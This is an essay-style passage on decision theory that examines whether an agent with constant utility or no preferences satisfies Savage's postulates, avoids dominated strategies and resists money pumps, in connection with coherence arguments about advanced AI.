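| P4 | Which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | Holds, since no prize is better than another. |
| P5 | The person strictly prefers some consequence to another. | Fails. |
| P6 | If a person strictly prefers one act to another, some division of the states into finitely many events is so fine that changing either act on any one of them leaves the preference intact. | Holds, since there are no strict preferences. |
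| P7 | If, given an event, one act is at least as good as every consequence another act could have there, it is at least as good as that other act given the event. The same holds with "at most". | Holds, since every act is at least as good as every other. |

A sensible agent can fail one of these postulates. Denti (2015), in *Subjective Expected Utility*, points out that Savage's theory does not apply when there are finitely many states. Suppose a cook considers only two states, "good" and "rotten", thinks the egg may be good, and would rather have an omelette than no omelette. He prefers an act that gives him an omelette if the egg is good, and nothing otherwise, to an act that gives him nothing in either case. P6 requires that a small enough change to the second act would not remove this preference. But with two states, even the smallest change affects a whole state. Changing the second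 act so that it gives an omelette if the egg is good turns it into the first act, and the preference disappears. This cook therefore fails P6, although a cook who does not care about anything would satisfy it.

The identity and empty relations fail P1 because they are incomplete, and they also lack the strict preference that P5 requires. The second failure is easy to miss because Savage defines "g is preferred to f" to mean that g ≼ f is false, where g ≼ f means that g is not preferred to f. Under this definition, the identity relation makes each of two different acts preferred to the other, which is absurd. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, also requires f ≼ g to be true, and notes that the two definitions agree if P1 holds. Savage's definition therefore only makes sense for an agent whose preferences are complete.

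### Why Savage needs P5

Savage wanted to learn what people believe from what they choose, because he distrusted introspection. He imagines a man holding two unbroken eggs, one brown and one white. An experimenter offers the man a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good. She will exchange both eggs for good ones in any case, so he has no other stake in the answer. If he names the brown egg, Savage concludes that he thinks it at least as likely to be good as the white one. P4 ensures that his answer would be the same for a different prize, and P5 ensures that something would count as a prize for him. If he doesn't care about the dollar or anything else, he may name either egg, and his answer is no evidence of what he believes.

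Savage's test for indifference, in which a small bonus should settle the choice, works like the sweetening test and has the same limitation. He admits that it begs the question to some extent, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

Savage's null events show the problem more precisely. An event is null for a person if he is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what happens on that event. Such a person seems to consider the event practically impossible. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Uncertainty* explains that if someone remains indifferent however widely two acts differ on an event, it is plausible to infer that he does not expect it to happen.

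For an agent who is indifferent to everything, every event is null. By this inference, the indifferent cook would be certain both that the egg is not good and that it is not rotten. Savage noticed the difficulty and called the case pathological. He wrote that if the set of all states is null, the right interpretation is that the person "simply doesn't care what happens to him". He thought this was imaginable, especially if the theory covers only a narrow range of consequences, but uninteresting. He introduced P5 to exclude it.

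For an agent with the identity relation, by contrast, no possible event is null, because changing an act on such an event produces an act that is neither better than, worse than, nor as good as the original. But this agent also prefers no prize to any other, so its choices reveal just as little about its beliefs.

Mayo-Wilson's proofs show where Savage's argument uses P5. Savage counts one event as no more probable than another if betting on the second is at least as good as betting on the first whenever the prize for winning is strictly better than the prize for losing. A universally indifferent agent never finds one prize strictly better than another, so the condition holds automatically for any two events. The certain event that the egg is either good or rotten would then be no more probable than the impossible event that it is neither. Any sensible comparison of probabilities must rank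 a certain event strictly above an impossible one, and Mayo-Wilson needs P5 to prove that Savage's does.

We can still describe the indifferent cook as maximizing expected utility. If every consequence has utility 5, every act has an expected utility of 5, whether the egg has a 90% or a 10% chance of being good. Every probability function therefore fits the cook's preferences equally well, and there is no reason to attribute one to him over another. Savage's theorem needs P5 to establish a single probability function. Without P5, we can't infer the cook's beliefs from his description as an expected-utility maximizer.

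A person can also be indifferent to what happens in only some events. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, give the example of someone who does not care what happens to his wealth after he dies. If the acts affect only his wealth, the events in which he dies are null, although he may think them quite likely. He satisfies P5 because he cares what happens to his money while he is alive. If he also meets the other postulates, Savage's theorem gives his death a probability of zero. P5 therefore excludes only indifference to everything. It does not guarantee that the person considers a null event impossible.

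### The same condition in other theories

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a simpler way to derive probabilities, which combines uncertain events with lotteries whose probabilities are known. As MIT OpenCourseWare describes it, the method starts with an agent who strictly prefers one consequence, x, to another, y. It compares a bet that gives x if an event happens and y otherwise with a lottery that gives x with a known probability and y otherwise. The agent's probability for the event is the known probability that makes the agent indifferent between the bet and the lottery. For example, if someone is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains tomorrow and having a 30% chance of the same prize, their probability for rain is 0.3.

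The method requires x to be strictly better than y. A universally indifferent agent would be indifferent between the bet on rain and the lottery at 30%, 1% or 99%, so, as in Savage's theory, its preferences fit any probability of rain.

Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem, treats both acts and consequences as propositions. The agent ranks propositions by how good it would be if they were true. If two propositions cannot both be true, the value of "one or the other" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities.

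Suppose an agent considers A and B equally good, and we want to know whether it also considers them equally likely. We can find out by combining each with a third proposition C that is better or worse than both. Let A and B each have a value of 4 and C a value of 0, and let the probabilities of A, B and C be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. "A or C" is worth (0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.4 = 2, and "B or C" is worth (0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.8 = 3. The agent prefers "B or C", so it must consider B more likely than A. If C also had a value of 4, both combinations would be worth 4 whatever the probabilities were.

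In Jeffrey's theory, we can infer something about an agent's probabilities from its choices only if the agent ranks at least one proposition above or below its negation. If it ranked every proposition equally with its negation, the averaging rule would make the agent indifferent among all propositions.

Any theory that derives beliefs from preferences probably needs a condition that rules out total indifference, even if it drops many of Savage's other assumptions. Savage assumes that for every consequence, some act produces it in every state. These constant acts would include one that guarantees a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, consider this assumption highly counterintuitive. They show that, for acts with finitely many possible consequences, two constant acts that are not equally good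 are enough.

In the theory, bets between these two constant acts determine the agent's probabilities, and the acts' consequences, with utilities of 0 and 1, fix the scale for all other utilities. Suppose an act gives some other consequence with probability 0.5 and the utility-0 consequence otherwise. If the agent finds this act exactly as good as a bet that gives the utility-1 consequence with probability 0.2 and the utility-0 consequence otherwise, then the new consequence has utility 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the two constant acts were equally good, their consequences would have the same utility and could not fix a scale.

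### Whether rationality requires a strict preference

Savage offers his postulates mainly as standards of consistency, comparable to the rules of logic, and he would use them "to police my own decisions". But he defends P5, the assumption that there is at least one worthwhile prize, very differently from P1. When he notices that he prefers f to g, g to h and h to f, which violates P1, he says he feels uncomfortable in much the same way as when he finds a contradiction in his beliefs, and he has no difficulty in reversing one of the preferences. He mentions no such discomfort about indifference. He calls P5 "innocuous" and says that a context in which it failed would be "too trivial to merit study". This is a reason for leaving the case out of a book, but it does not imply that the indifferent person has made a mistake.

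Later authors mostly treat P5 as a condition for applying the theory. Denti calls it a non-triviality requirement. Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, distinguishes rationality axioms, which any reflective person should satisfy, from structure axioms, which limit the situations a theory applies to. He classifies P5 and P6 as structure axioms and Savage's other five postulates as rationality axioms.

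Suppes illustrates the distinction with a bread distributor who must order 700, 800 or 900 loaves before he knows whether it will rain. An order of 700 earns him $21 either way. An order of 800 earns $19 if it rains and $24 if it does not, and an order of 900 earns $17 if it rains and $26.50 if it does not. One axiom of Suppes's own theory requires that for any two decisions there is a third whose consequence is halfway between theirs in every state. If the distributor values each dollar equally, the decision halfway between ordering 700 and 900 loaves would earn $19 in rain and $23.75 otherwise, but no available order earns those amounts. Suppes is reluctant to call him irrational for having too few options, and prefers to say that the theory does not apply to his situation.

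It seems reasonable to treat P5 in the same way, although here the agent lacks a preference rather than an option. Suppes's theory has no equivalent of P5. None of its eleven axioms requires a strict preference, so a universally indifferent agent can satisfy them all. Such an agent would satisfy the axiom that gives the bread distributor trouble, because to an indifferent agent every decision is halfway between any two others.

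Suppes (1960), in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, proposes a more exact test. An axiom is a pure axiom of rationality only if, whenever it holds for a set of options, it also holds for every smaller set taken from it. Transitivity passes because removing options cannot create a violation, but P5 fails. Suppose someone strictly prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C. P5 holds for the three options, but if A becomes unavailable, only indifference remains and P5 no longer holds. She has not changed her mind about anything, so it would be strange to say she had become less rational.

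The test is not decisive, since one could reject Suppes's idea of what a pure axiom is. One could also argue that some kinds of indifference are irrational in themselves. A person who did not mind whether he spent the next year in agony would seem to be missing a reason he ought to recognise. But P5 expresses this thought poorly. He would satisfy it if he merely preferred one saucer colour to another, and so would someone who strictly preferred agony to comfort. If total indifference is irrational, it is because of what the agent fails to care about, and Savage's postulates do not require an agent to care about anything in particular.

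Savage's theory deals with dominance in P2 and P3, not in P5. His informal "sure-thing principle" is that if a person would prefer one act to another whether or not some event occurred, he should prefer it without knowing whether the event occurred. Baccelli and Hartmann, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, describe this as an overarching dominance condition that motivates P2 and P3, and they show that each postulate is equivalent to a dominance condition. An agent that is indifferent between all acts satisfies both postulates.

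Whether an agent with constant utility satisfies "the axioms" depends on which axioms are meant. It satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's, where the probabilities are given, and Suppes's, which include no non-triviality condition. It fails Savage's, and it lacks the strict preference that Anscombe and Aumann's method starts from. In Jeffrey's theory, such an agent can value all propositions equally, but its probabilities cannot then be recovered from its preferences.

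An agent with constant utility is still coherent in the sense that matters for the argument about advanced AI. Thornley disputes the premise that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies if they cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility. This premise does not apply to an agent with constant utility, which can be represented that way with any probabilities. It does apply to a rock with no preferences, which no utility function represents. If the premise is true without exception, such a rock must be liable to pursue dominated strategies, even though there is nothing it would rather have.

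## Dominance by the agent's own preferences and by an outside standard

Whether a rock with no preferences can pursue a dominated strategy depends on the standard used to rank results. That standard could be the agent's preferences, its utility function, or a resource such as money. Taking a free dollar is better for most people by all three standards, but whether it is better for a rock depends on the standard.

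### Strict and weak dominance

Suppose someone finds a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. She can keep it for free or throw it away. One option weakly dominates another if its result is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Measured in money, keeping the ticket weakly dominates throwing it away, because it leaves her a dollar richer if it rains and no poorer if it doesn't. An option strictly dominates another if its result is better in every state. If the ticket also paid 50 cents in dry weather, keeping it would strictly dominate throwing it away.

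Coherence arguments usually concern weak dominance, though authors use different terms for it. Thornley calls a policy "strictly dominated" when another policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, which is weak dominance as defined here.

Comparing options state by state makes sense only if the choice does not affect which state occurs. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) lists this among the assumptions of Savage's theory. A bike lock, for instance, makes theft less likely. A cyclist who ignores this might wrongly conclude that she is better off without a lock in either case, because it is wasted if a thief takes the bike anyway and unnecessary if nobody tries. Comparing options this way also assumes that results are ranked the same in every state, and Baccelli and Hartmann note that one can dispute whether rationality requires this.

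Preferential gaps also make "worse in none" ambiguous. It could mean that the result is at least as good in every state, or only that it is never strictly worse. These meanings differ when the agent can't compare two results. For example, the woman has a gap between the wedding album and the Fabergé egg, with or without an extra dollar. Suppose she must choose among three options whose results depend on which of three horses wins a race.

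| Option | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | egg with a dollar | album | egg |
| G | egg | egg with a dollar | album |
| H | album | egg | egg with a dollar |

F is better than G if horse 1 wins, and she can't compare them otherwise. In the same way, G is better than H if horse 2 wins, and H is better than F if horse 3 wins. If "never strictly worse" were enough, F would dominate G, G would dominate H and H would dominate F, so she could not avoid choosing a dominated option. Requiring the result to be at least as good in every state avoids this problem. The choice of definition does not matter for a rock, since both definitions also require a strict preference in at least one state.

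Choosing a dominated option isn't always a mistake either. Suppose a genie offers to pay someone any whole number of dollars she names. Whatever number she picks, a higher one dominates it. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) discusses a principle that rules out a dominated option only if the menu also contains an undominated one. A referee thought the statistician Bruno de Finetti might have had this principle in mind. The genie's offer poses no such difficulty for a universally indifferent agent, because its own preferences rank no answer above any other.

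### A rock and a free dollar

Suppose someone offers a rock a free dollar, and the rock does not take it. If outcomes are measured in money, taking the dollar strictly dominates leaving it, because the rock would be a dollar richer in every state.

If the rock has a constant utility function that assigns 5 to every outcome, it gets 5 whether it takes the dollar or leaves it, so it loses no utility either way.

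If the rock has no preferences, neither taking nor leaving the dollar is at least as good as the other for it. By the formal definition, leaving the dollar is then not dominated. But this tells us very little, because no result is better or worse for the rock. When dominance is judged by the agent's own preferences, such a rock is an exception to the first premise of the coherence argument, since no utility function represents it and yet it cannot pursue a dominated strategy.

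A remark by Yudkowsky on 13 March 2023 seems to favour the money standard. Another participant in the discussion of Thornley's essay had suggested studying agents that no one can money-pump but do not maximize utility. Yudkowsky replied that an agent is dominated if it passes up free money, even if nobody pumps money out of it.

Yudkowsky was right that dominance does not require an exploiter. It depends on which alternatives were available, so an agent can do worse than it could have without losing anything it started with. Robert, the hospital administrator with inconsistent prices per life, saved fewer people than he could have, though nobody tricked him. But Yudkowsky's remark also depends on the agent wanting money or something money would help it get. He stated a similar condition when discussing Alice's apples and may have taken it for granted here. Whether agents with some preferences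 and some gaps would forgo money is a separate question.

There is still a good case for counting resources, because money, energy and materials serve many different aims. An observer who does not know what an agent wants can reasonably guess that it would be better off with more of them. Observers can also count resources, whereas they have to infer preferences and can excuse almost any loss by supposing that the agent wanted it. One commenter noted that an agent could come to enjoy losing resources, which would turn "a 'leak' into an 'expenditure'". They also suggested that we might worry less about an agent that is happy to lose time, energy and materials, because it would compete less strongly for them. If the concern is competition over resources, an agent's gains and losses matter even if the agent does not care about them.

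Coherence arguments claim that an agent that violates coherence requirements does worse by its own preferences. Judging agents by how much money they end up with tests a different claim. Under that standard, maximizing expected utility does not protect an agent from dominated strategies. A hermit who would rather own nothing maximizes expected utility by refusing a dollar, and an agent with constant utility may refuse it too.

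The money standard removes the exception to the first premise, since a rock with no preferences leaves the dollar and so pursues a dominated strategy. But it also changes the second premise, which becomes the claim that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pass up free resources. People use the coherence argument partly to predict that such systems will gather resources, so using this premise means assuming much of what they want to show.

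It can also be unclear which resources to count. Picking up a dollar takes a little energy, so if we count energy as well as money, neither taking nor leaving the dollar dominates the other. We could use an agent's preferences to judge whether the dollar is worth the effort, but a rock has no preferences. Resources are a sensible stand-in for an agent's preferences when we have reason to think it wants something they can provide, and we have no reason to think that about a rock.

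### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky's main mathematical support was Wald's complete class theorem. It concerns decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A loss function measures how bad each result is, so a lower loss means a higher utility. Observations are partly random, so a rule has an expected loss in each state of the world. If there are two states, we can plot a rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in those states.

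For example, someone leaving home without a forecast can carry an umbrella, wear a hat or take nothing. Her losses, in units of discomfort, are:

| Rule | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | 2 | 2 |
| Wear a hat | 6 | 1 |
| Take nothing | 8 | 0 |

Neither of the other two rules dominates wearing a hat, because the umbrella is worse in dry weather and taking nothing is worse in rain. But she can also carry the umbrella with probability 0.4 and take nothing with probability 0.6. Her expected loss is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6 in rain and 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 in dry weather. Both are lower than the hat's losses, so this mixture strictly dominates the hat.

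A prior assigns a probability to each state before any observation. If the probability of rain is p, the umbrella has an expected loss of 2, taking nothing has 8p, and the hat has 1 + 5p. The umbrella is best if p is above one quarter, and taking nothing is best if p is below it. At one quarter, these two options and every mixture of them are equally good. The hat is never best. In this example, the undominated rules are exactly those that are optimal under some prior.

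A geometric argument explains the connection. Take a rule that nothing dominates, such as carrying the umbrella, whose point is (2, 2). Any point below and to the left would have a lower loss in both states, so no available rule lies there. Because she can mix rules, the available points form a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Some straight line through (2, 2) therefore separates the available points from the region below and to the left. The slope of this line corresponds to a prior under which all points on the line have the same expected loss and no available point has a lower one, so carrying the umbrella is optimal under that prior. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

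If the loss is constant, say 5 for every result, every rule falls on the point (5, 5). No rule is below or to the left of any other, so none is dominated. All rules have the same expected loss under any prior, so every rule is optimal for every prior. The complete class theorem therefore holds for a universally indifferent agent, but it doesn't rule out anything the agent might do.

The same happens if the loss depends on the weather but not on the agent's choice. If every rule has a loss of 7 in rain and 1 in dry weather, all the rules fall on (7, 1). This agent strictly prefers dry weather but can't affect the weather. The theorem permits it to do anything, as it does the indifferent agent.

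If a rock has no preferences, we can't draw the graph. Thornley explained to Yudkowsky how the proof fails without completeness. If an agent's preferences are incomplete, no single real-valued utility function represents them, so a policy has no coordinates. Without coordinates, there is no separating line or plane, so the proof yields no prior. Thornley's example was a powerful agent with a preferential gap, but the explanation applies equally to the rock.

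*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) shows a similar result for sequences of actions. An observer can explain a sequence as part of an optimal strategy, under some beliefs and information, exactly when the sequence is not "truly dominated". A sequence is truly dominated if some rule for replacing actions always improves on it and never makes any other sequence worse. An agent that followed such a sequence with positive probability could raise its expected payoff by adopting the rule, so its strategy was not optimal. With a constant payoff, no replacement improves anything, so no sequence is truly dominated and an observer can explain every sequence as optimal.

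### A thermometer stuck at 3

An agent with a real loss function can also follow a rule that ignores its surroundings. Suppose someone is estimating the temperature and her loss is the square of her error. A working thermometer's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 degree. If she reports the reading, her expected loss is 1 whatever the temperature is.

If she always reports 3 degrees, her loss is zero when the temperature is 3 degrees, 0.25 when it is 3.5 and 49 when it is 10. This is better than reporting the reading if the temperature is within 1 degree of 3, and worse if it is further away. Like a rock's behavior, her report doesn't depend on the reading. But some of the results are much worse than others by her own standard.

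Even so, no other rule dominates always reporting 3. A dominating rule would also need an expected loss of zero when the temperature is 3, so it would have to report 3 with probability 1 at that temperature. With normally distributed errors, any set of readings that has probability zero at one temperature has probability zero at every temperature. The rule would therefore report 3 with probability 1 at every temperature, so its expected loss would always equal that of always reporting 3.

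This argument depends on how large the thermometer's errors can be. If they were never more than 1 degree, a reading of 10 would show that the temperature was not 3. She could then report 10 whenever the reading was 10 or more, and 3 otherwise. This rule would never do worse than always reporting 3, whatever the true temperature, and it would sometimes give the right answer when the temperature was 10. It would therefore dominate always reporting 3.

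Under squared error, the best estimate is the average temperature according to the person's probabilities after seeing the reading. With normal errors, this average rises with the reading unless she was already certain of the temperature. Always reporting 3 is therefore optimal only if she was certain that the temperature is 3. Under constant loss, it is optimal for every prior.

Avoiding dominated rules is therefore a weak requirement. A person can satisfy it with an estimate that is perfect at one temperature and disastrous at nearly every other. We can criticize the stuck thermometer only by saying that certainty about 3 degrees is unreasonable, which does not follow from dominance.

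### Priors that rule out some states

The stuck thermometer also shows why the theorem must be stated carefully. Thornley describes it as an equivalence, in which a policy is not weakly dominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some prior that gives every state positive probability. One direction always holds when there are finitely many states. A policy that maximizes expected utility under such a prior can't be weakly dominated, because a policy that was better in at least one state and worse in none would have higher expected utility under that prior.

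The other direction can fail. Suppose the temperature is either 3 or 4, and a person with no thermometer may report any number. If she reports 3, her losses are 0 and 1. Any other report has a positive loss when the temperature is 3, so nothing dominates reporting 3. But if she thinks the probability of 4 is q, her best report is 3 + q. With q = 0.01, reporting 3.01 gives an expected loss of 0.0099, against 0.01 for reporting 3. Reporting 3 is best only if she gives 4 a probability of zero.

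The equivalence does hold if there are finitely many rules to mix, as in the umbrella example. If she could report only 3 or 4, reporting 3 would be optimal for any q up to one half. The table below assumes finitely many states and allows mixing.

| Claim about a rule | When it holds |
|---|---|
| If it is optimal for a prior that gives every state positive probability, nothing weakly dominates it. | Always |
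| If it is optimal for some prior, nothing strictly dominates it. | Always |
| If it is optimal for some prior, nothing weakly dominates it. | Not always |
| If nothing strictly dominates it, it is optimal for some prior. | Always |
| If nothing weakly dominates it, it is optimal for a prior that gives every state positive probability. | When there are finitely many rules to mix, but not always otherwise |

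With infinitely many states, a rule can be undominated without being exactly optimal under any prior. For example, if the temperature could be any real number, no rule dominates reporting the thermometer's reading, but this rule only gets closer to optimal as the prior gets wider. General versions of the theorem therefore have to include limits of optimal rules as well as optimal rules.

The third claim in the table matters for coherence arguments because it means an expected-utility maximizer can choose a weakly dominated option. The finder of the ticket that pays $1 if it rains, for example, likes money but is certain that it won't rain. Keeping the ticket and throwing it away have the same expected utility for her, so she may throw it away, even though keeping it is better by her own preferences if it rains and no worse if it doesn't.

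One response is to require every state to have positive probability. Savage's theory instead ignores improvements on null events, events that make no difference to the agent's preferences. Baccelli and Hartmann give the dominance condition equivalent to his third postulate when preferences are complete and transitive. It divides the states into finitely many events so that each act has a single result on each event. If one act's result is at least as good as another's on every event, the act must be at least as good overall. If its result is also strictly better on an event that is not null, the agent must strictly prefer it. The woman with the ticket satisfies this condition because rain is a null event for her.

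### Savage's axioms with infinitely many states

Savage's axioms do not guarantee that an agent will prefer an act that is better in every state, even with null events set aside. Shuo Li presents this result in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026), a post based on joint work with Jingni Yang. Li's Strict Dominance condition requires an agent to strictly prefer one act to another if its results are at least as good in every state and strictly better on some event that is not null. Li argues that no preferences can satisfy both this condition and all seven of Savage's postulates when there are countably infinitely many states, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The same holds for larger infinite sets of states under the axiom of constructibility, an optional assumption in set theory that restricts which sets exist.

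The result depends on Savage's counting every set of states as an event and requiring only finite additivity. Finite additivity means that the probability that one of finitely many non-overlapping events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. His postulates imply that there are infinitely many states and that each has probability zero. A countable set of states can meet these conditions under finite additivity. It cannot under countable additivity, which extends the rule to infinite sequences of events, because the probabilities of all the states would then add up to zero instead of one.

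Suppose a process picks a positive whole number. The agent gives each number a probability of zero, but gives the even numbers together a probability of one half. A free ticket pays 1/n dollars if the number is n, so it pays $1 for 1 and 50 cents for 2. The agent values these amounts in proportion to their size. The numbers from 1 to 99 have a total probability of zero, and every other number pays at most a cent, so the ticket is worth at most a cent to the agent. The same reasoning with the numbers from 1 to 999 lowers this limit to a tenth of a cent, and longer ranges bring it as close to zero as we like, so the ticket is worth nothing to the agent. The agent is therefore indifferent between taking the ticket and leaving it, even though it pays something whatever number is picked.

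An agent that likes money and satisfies all of Savage's postulates may therefore pass up free money. Unlike the rock, it then does worse by its own preferences in every state than if it had taken the money.

Savage's sixth postulate rules out ranking the ticket even slightly above nothing. If the agent strictly preferred the ticket, there would have to be some division of the numbers into finitely many events such that it would still prefer the ticket to a dollar paid on any one of them. But at least one of those events has positive probability, and a dollar paid on that event is worth more than the ticket, however small the probability. At one in a thousand, for example, it is worth a tenth of a cent. Savage's seventh postulate, which Pawitan and Lee label "strong dominance", implies here only that the ticket is at least as good as nothing.

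This is consistent with Baccelli and Hartmann's result, because their condition divides the states into finitely many events with a fixed outcome on each. The ticket instead has infinitely many different payoffs, which become arbitrarily small. If the smallest payoff were a cent, the ticket would be worth at least a cent and the agent would strictly prefer it. *Savage Without Monotonicity* describes the general construction, in which an event with positive probability is divided into null pieces and the improvements on those pieces shrink towards zero in utility.

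Li acknowledges two earlier results. In 1993, Peter Wakker proved that Savage's axioms usually conflict with a related condition, strict stochastic dominance. In 1997, Maxwell Stinchcombe gave an example with countably many states in which an agent is indifferent between an act and one that is better in every state. Li's claim is more general because it covers every set of preferences that satisfies Savage's postulates, given the assumption about set theory where it is needed.

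One way to avoid the problem is to count only some sets of states as events and require countable additivity. Li agrees that expected utility and Strict Dominance are compatible in this setting, which is the usual one in probability theory. However, the theory then no longer covers every possible act. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* argues that Savage's wide range of acts is harmless because an agent can rank additional hypothetical options without changing its original preferences. Li suspects that this wide range causes most of the conflict, but has not been able to separate its effect from that of Savage's other assumptions. The other way to avoid the problem is to weaken some of Savage's postulates, which would mean giving up his version of expected-utility theory.

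Li calls the implications for AI speculative and leaves open whether the states that matter to an agent are effectively infinite in number. A real ticket also can't pay ever smaller fractions of a cent. The result is therefore better evidence about Savage's theory than about how any AI system would behave.

Li shows that some agents who can be represented as maximizing expected utility may pursue dominated strategies. This undermines the idea that maximizing expected utility is always enough to avoid such strategies. But the result does not contradict the premise that Thornley disputes, which is about agents who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility.

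An agent with constant utility satisfies Strict Dominance no matter how many states there are, because no outcome is strictly better for it than another. It is not a counterexample to Li's result, because it violates Savage's fifth postulate. The free ticket creates a problem only for an agent that wants the money.

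## Money pumps and Dutch books against an agent that wants nothing

In a money pump or a Dutch book, another party causes the loss through a series of trades or a set of bets, whereas an agent can pass up a free dollar on its own. A rock neither trades nor bets, so nobody can exploit it this way. But an agent that is indifferent to everything might accept offers that would ruin anyone else.

### The pump for cyclic preferences

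In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a coffee drinker choosing among cups A, B and C, which contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. She can't taste the difference between A and B or between B and C, so in each of those pairs she prefers the cup with less sugar. She can taste the difference between A and C, and there she prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

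Suppose she has cup A, and a waiter charges a penny for each trade. She pays to trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the cup she started with and three cents less, and the waiter can repeat the trades.

She might try to avoid the money pump by refusing to pay for anything. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y also strictly prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. She would then always pay some amount for a cup she prefers, even if it is less than a penny.

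She can also escape if she knows all three offers in advance. She foresees that if she accepted the second trade she would accept the third too, and end up back with A and three cents poorer. She would rather keep C and be out one cent, so she makes the first trade and declines the second. She has then paid only for a cup she prefers to the one she had.

Gustafsson's improved version works even if she looks ahead. The waiter first offers to let her keep A and to make no more offers if she pays a penny. If she declines, he offers to exchange A for B at no charge, and if she declines that too, he offers to exchange A for C. She knows that she would accept C at the last step, so at the second step she is choosing between B and C and would take B. At the first step she is therefore choosing between B and A minus a penny. She prefers A minus a penny, so she pays, although she could have kept A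 for free by declining all three offers. Gustafsson blames her cyclic preferences, since paying is sensible given what she would do later.

A money pump works only if the agent accepts the trades and strictly prefers something it could have kept to what it ends up with. A rock meets neither condition. It does not accept trades, and it has no strict preferences, so there is no preference cycle to exploit.

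Someone could take three pennies off a rock and leave a lump of sugar in their place. If we count a lack of resistance as acceptance, the rock has accepted a trade. But it does not strictly prefer the pennies to the sugar, so this is not a money pump.

### An agent that accepts every trade

A universally indifferent agent can still act. Suppose such an agent has an apple and $100, and accepts every trade. Someone gives it an orange for the apple and a dollar, then returns the apple for the orange and another dollar. After a hundred such trades, the agent has its apple and no money. Its utility function assigns 5 to both what it had at the start and what it has now, so by its own standard it has lost nothing.

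The agent has paid $100 for an apple it already had, but this is not a money pump in Gustafsson's sense. His pump must leave the agent with a soured option, which is worse in some respect that the agent cares about. He says that the payment can be in money to fit the idea of exploitation, but that what matters is that the agent prefers what it started with. For an agent that does not care about money, the apple alone is no worse than the apple with $100.

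The coffee drinker's preferences also require her to pay the penny, whereas the indifferent agent's preferences permit it to accept or refuse each trade.

This agent and the inert rock can have the same constant utility function, yet they behave in opposite ways. An agent that accepted only trades offered on Tuesdays could have that utility function too. We therefore can't predict from a constant utility function that an object will stay still, and we expect rocks to stay still because of what we know about rocks.

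### Picking

People often have to act without a preference between their options. In their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking. By their definition, which Cass Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine which option they take, and can only pick when their preferences do not favour any option. Someone who takes one of many identical cans from a supermarket shelf is picking.

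Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of seemingly identical candies from which you may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. People have no trouble taking a candy, although Leibniz, whom she quotes, held that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", because a choice needs some reason. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from tossing a coin or following a hunch. He argues that picking is as possible and desirable as choosing in the right circumstances, but needs a different kind of justification.

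The candy example assumes that you strictly prefer having a candy to having none, which gives you a reason to take a candy but no reason to take any particular one. A universally indifferent agent has no reason to take one at all, because leaving the bowl alone is just as good to it. If it does take one, it has picked both whether to take a candy and which one to take.

The agent that spends $100 is picking in this broad sense, because it accepts each trade even though its preferences do not favour accepting over refusing. It seems more natural to say that the rock neither picks nor chooses, although one could say that it picks staying put.

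### Bewley's rule

Economists have proposed more definite rules for agents whose preferences do not settle what to do. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) combines incomplete preferences with an inertia assumption, under which an agent keeps what it has, or continues its existing plan, unless it strictly prefers an alternative. Bewley wanted to explain why people who disagree about an uncertain event rarely bet with each other, when standard theory seems to imply that they should.

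Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6 but cannot be more precise. If a ticket pays $1 when it rains, she will buy it for less than 30 cents, because it is then worth more than its price at every probability in her range. She will sell it for more than 60 cents, because it is then worth less than its price at every probability in her range. At 45 cents, she will neither buy nor sell.

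If a friend's range is 0.5 to 0.8, the friend will buy a ticket for less than 50 cents and sell one for more than 80. The woman and the friend disagree about the weather, but neither will buy from the other at any price. If the friend's range were 0.7 to 0.9, the woman would sell the friend a ticket for 65 cents.

Bewley's rule prevents a money pump when the offers come as surprises. The agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has, and strict preference is transitive in Bewley's theory, so after any number of trades the agent has something strictly better than what it started with. If the agent foresees the offers, its choices may appear intransitive, but Bewley says following an undominated plan still prevents a pump.

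He says that this rule is consistent with rationality but that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality", and that an agent could equally well switch to an incomparable option. This modest defence shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation, but gives little reason to think that every such agent will.

A rock behaves like the limiting case of the rule. The wider the woman's range of probabilities, the fewer bets she will accept. But she will take a free ticket however wide the range is, because Bewley assumes that more utility is better and gives every state a positive probability. She would behave like a rock only if she also had no interest in the prize. Nothing would then be strictly better than what she had, so under the rule she would never move.

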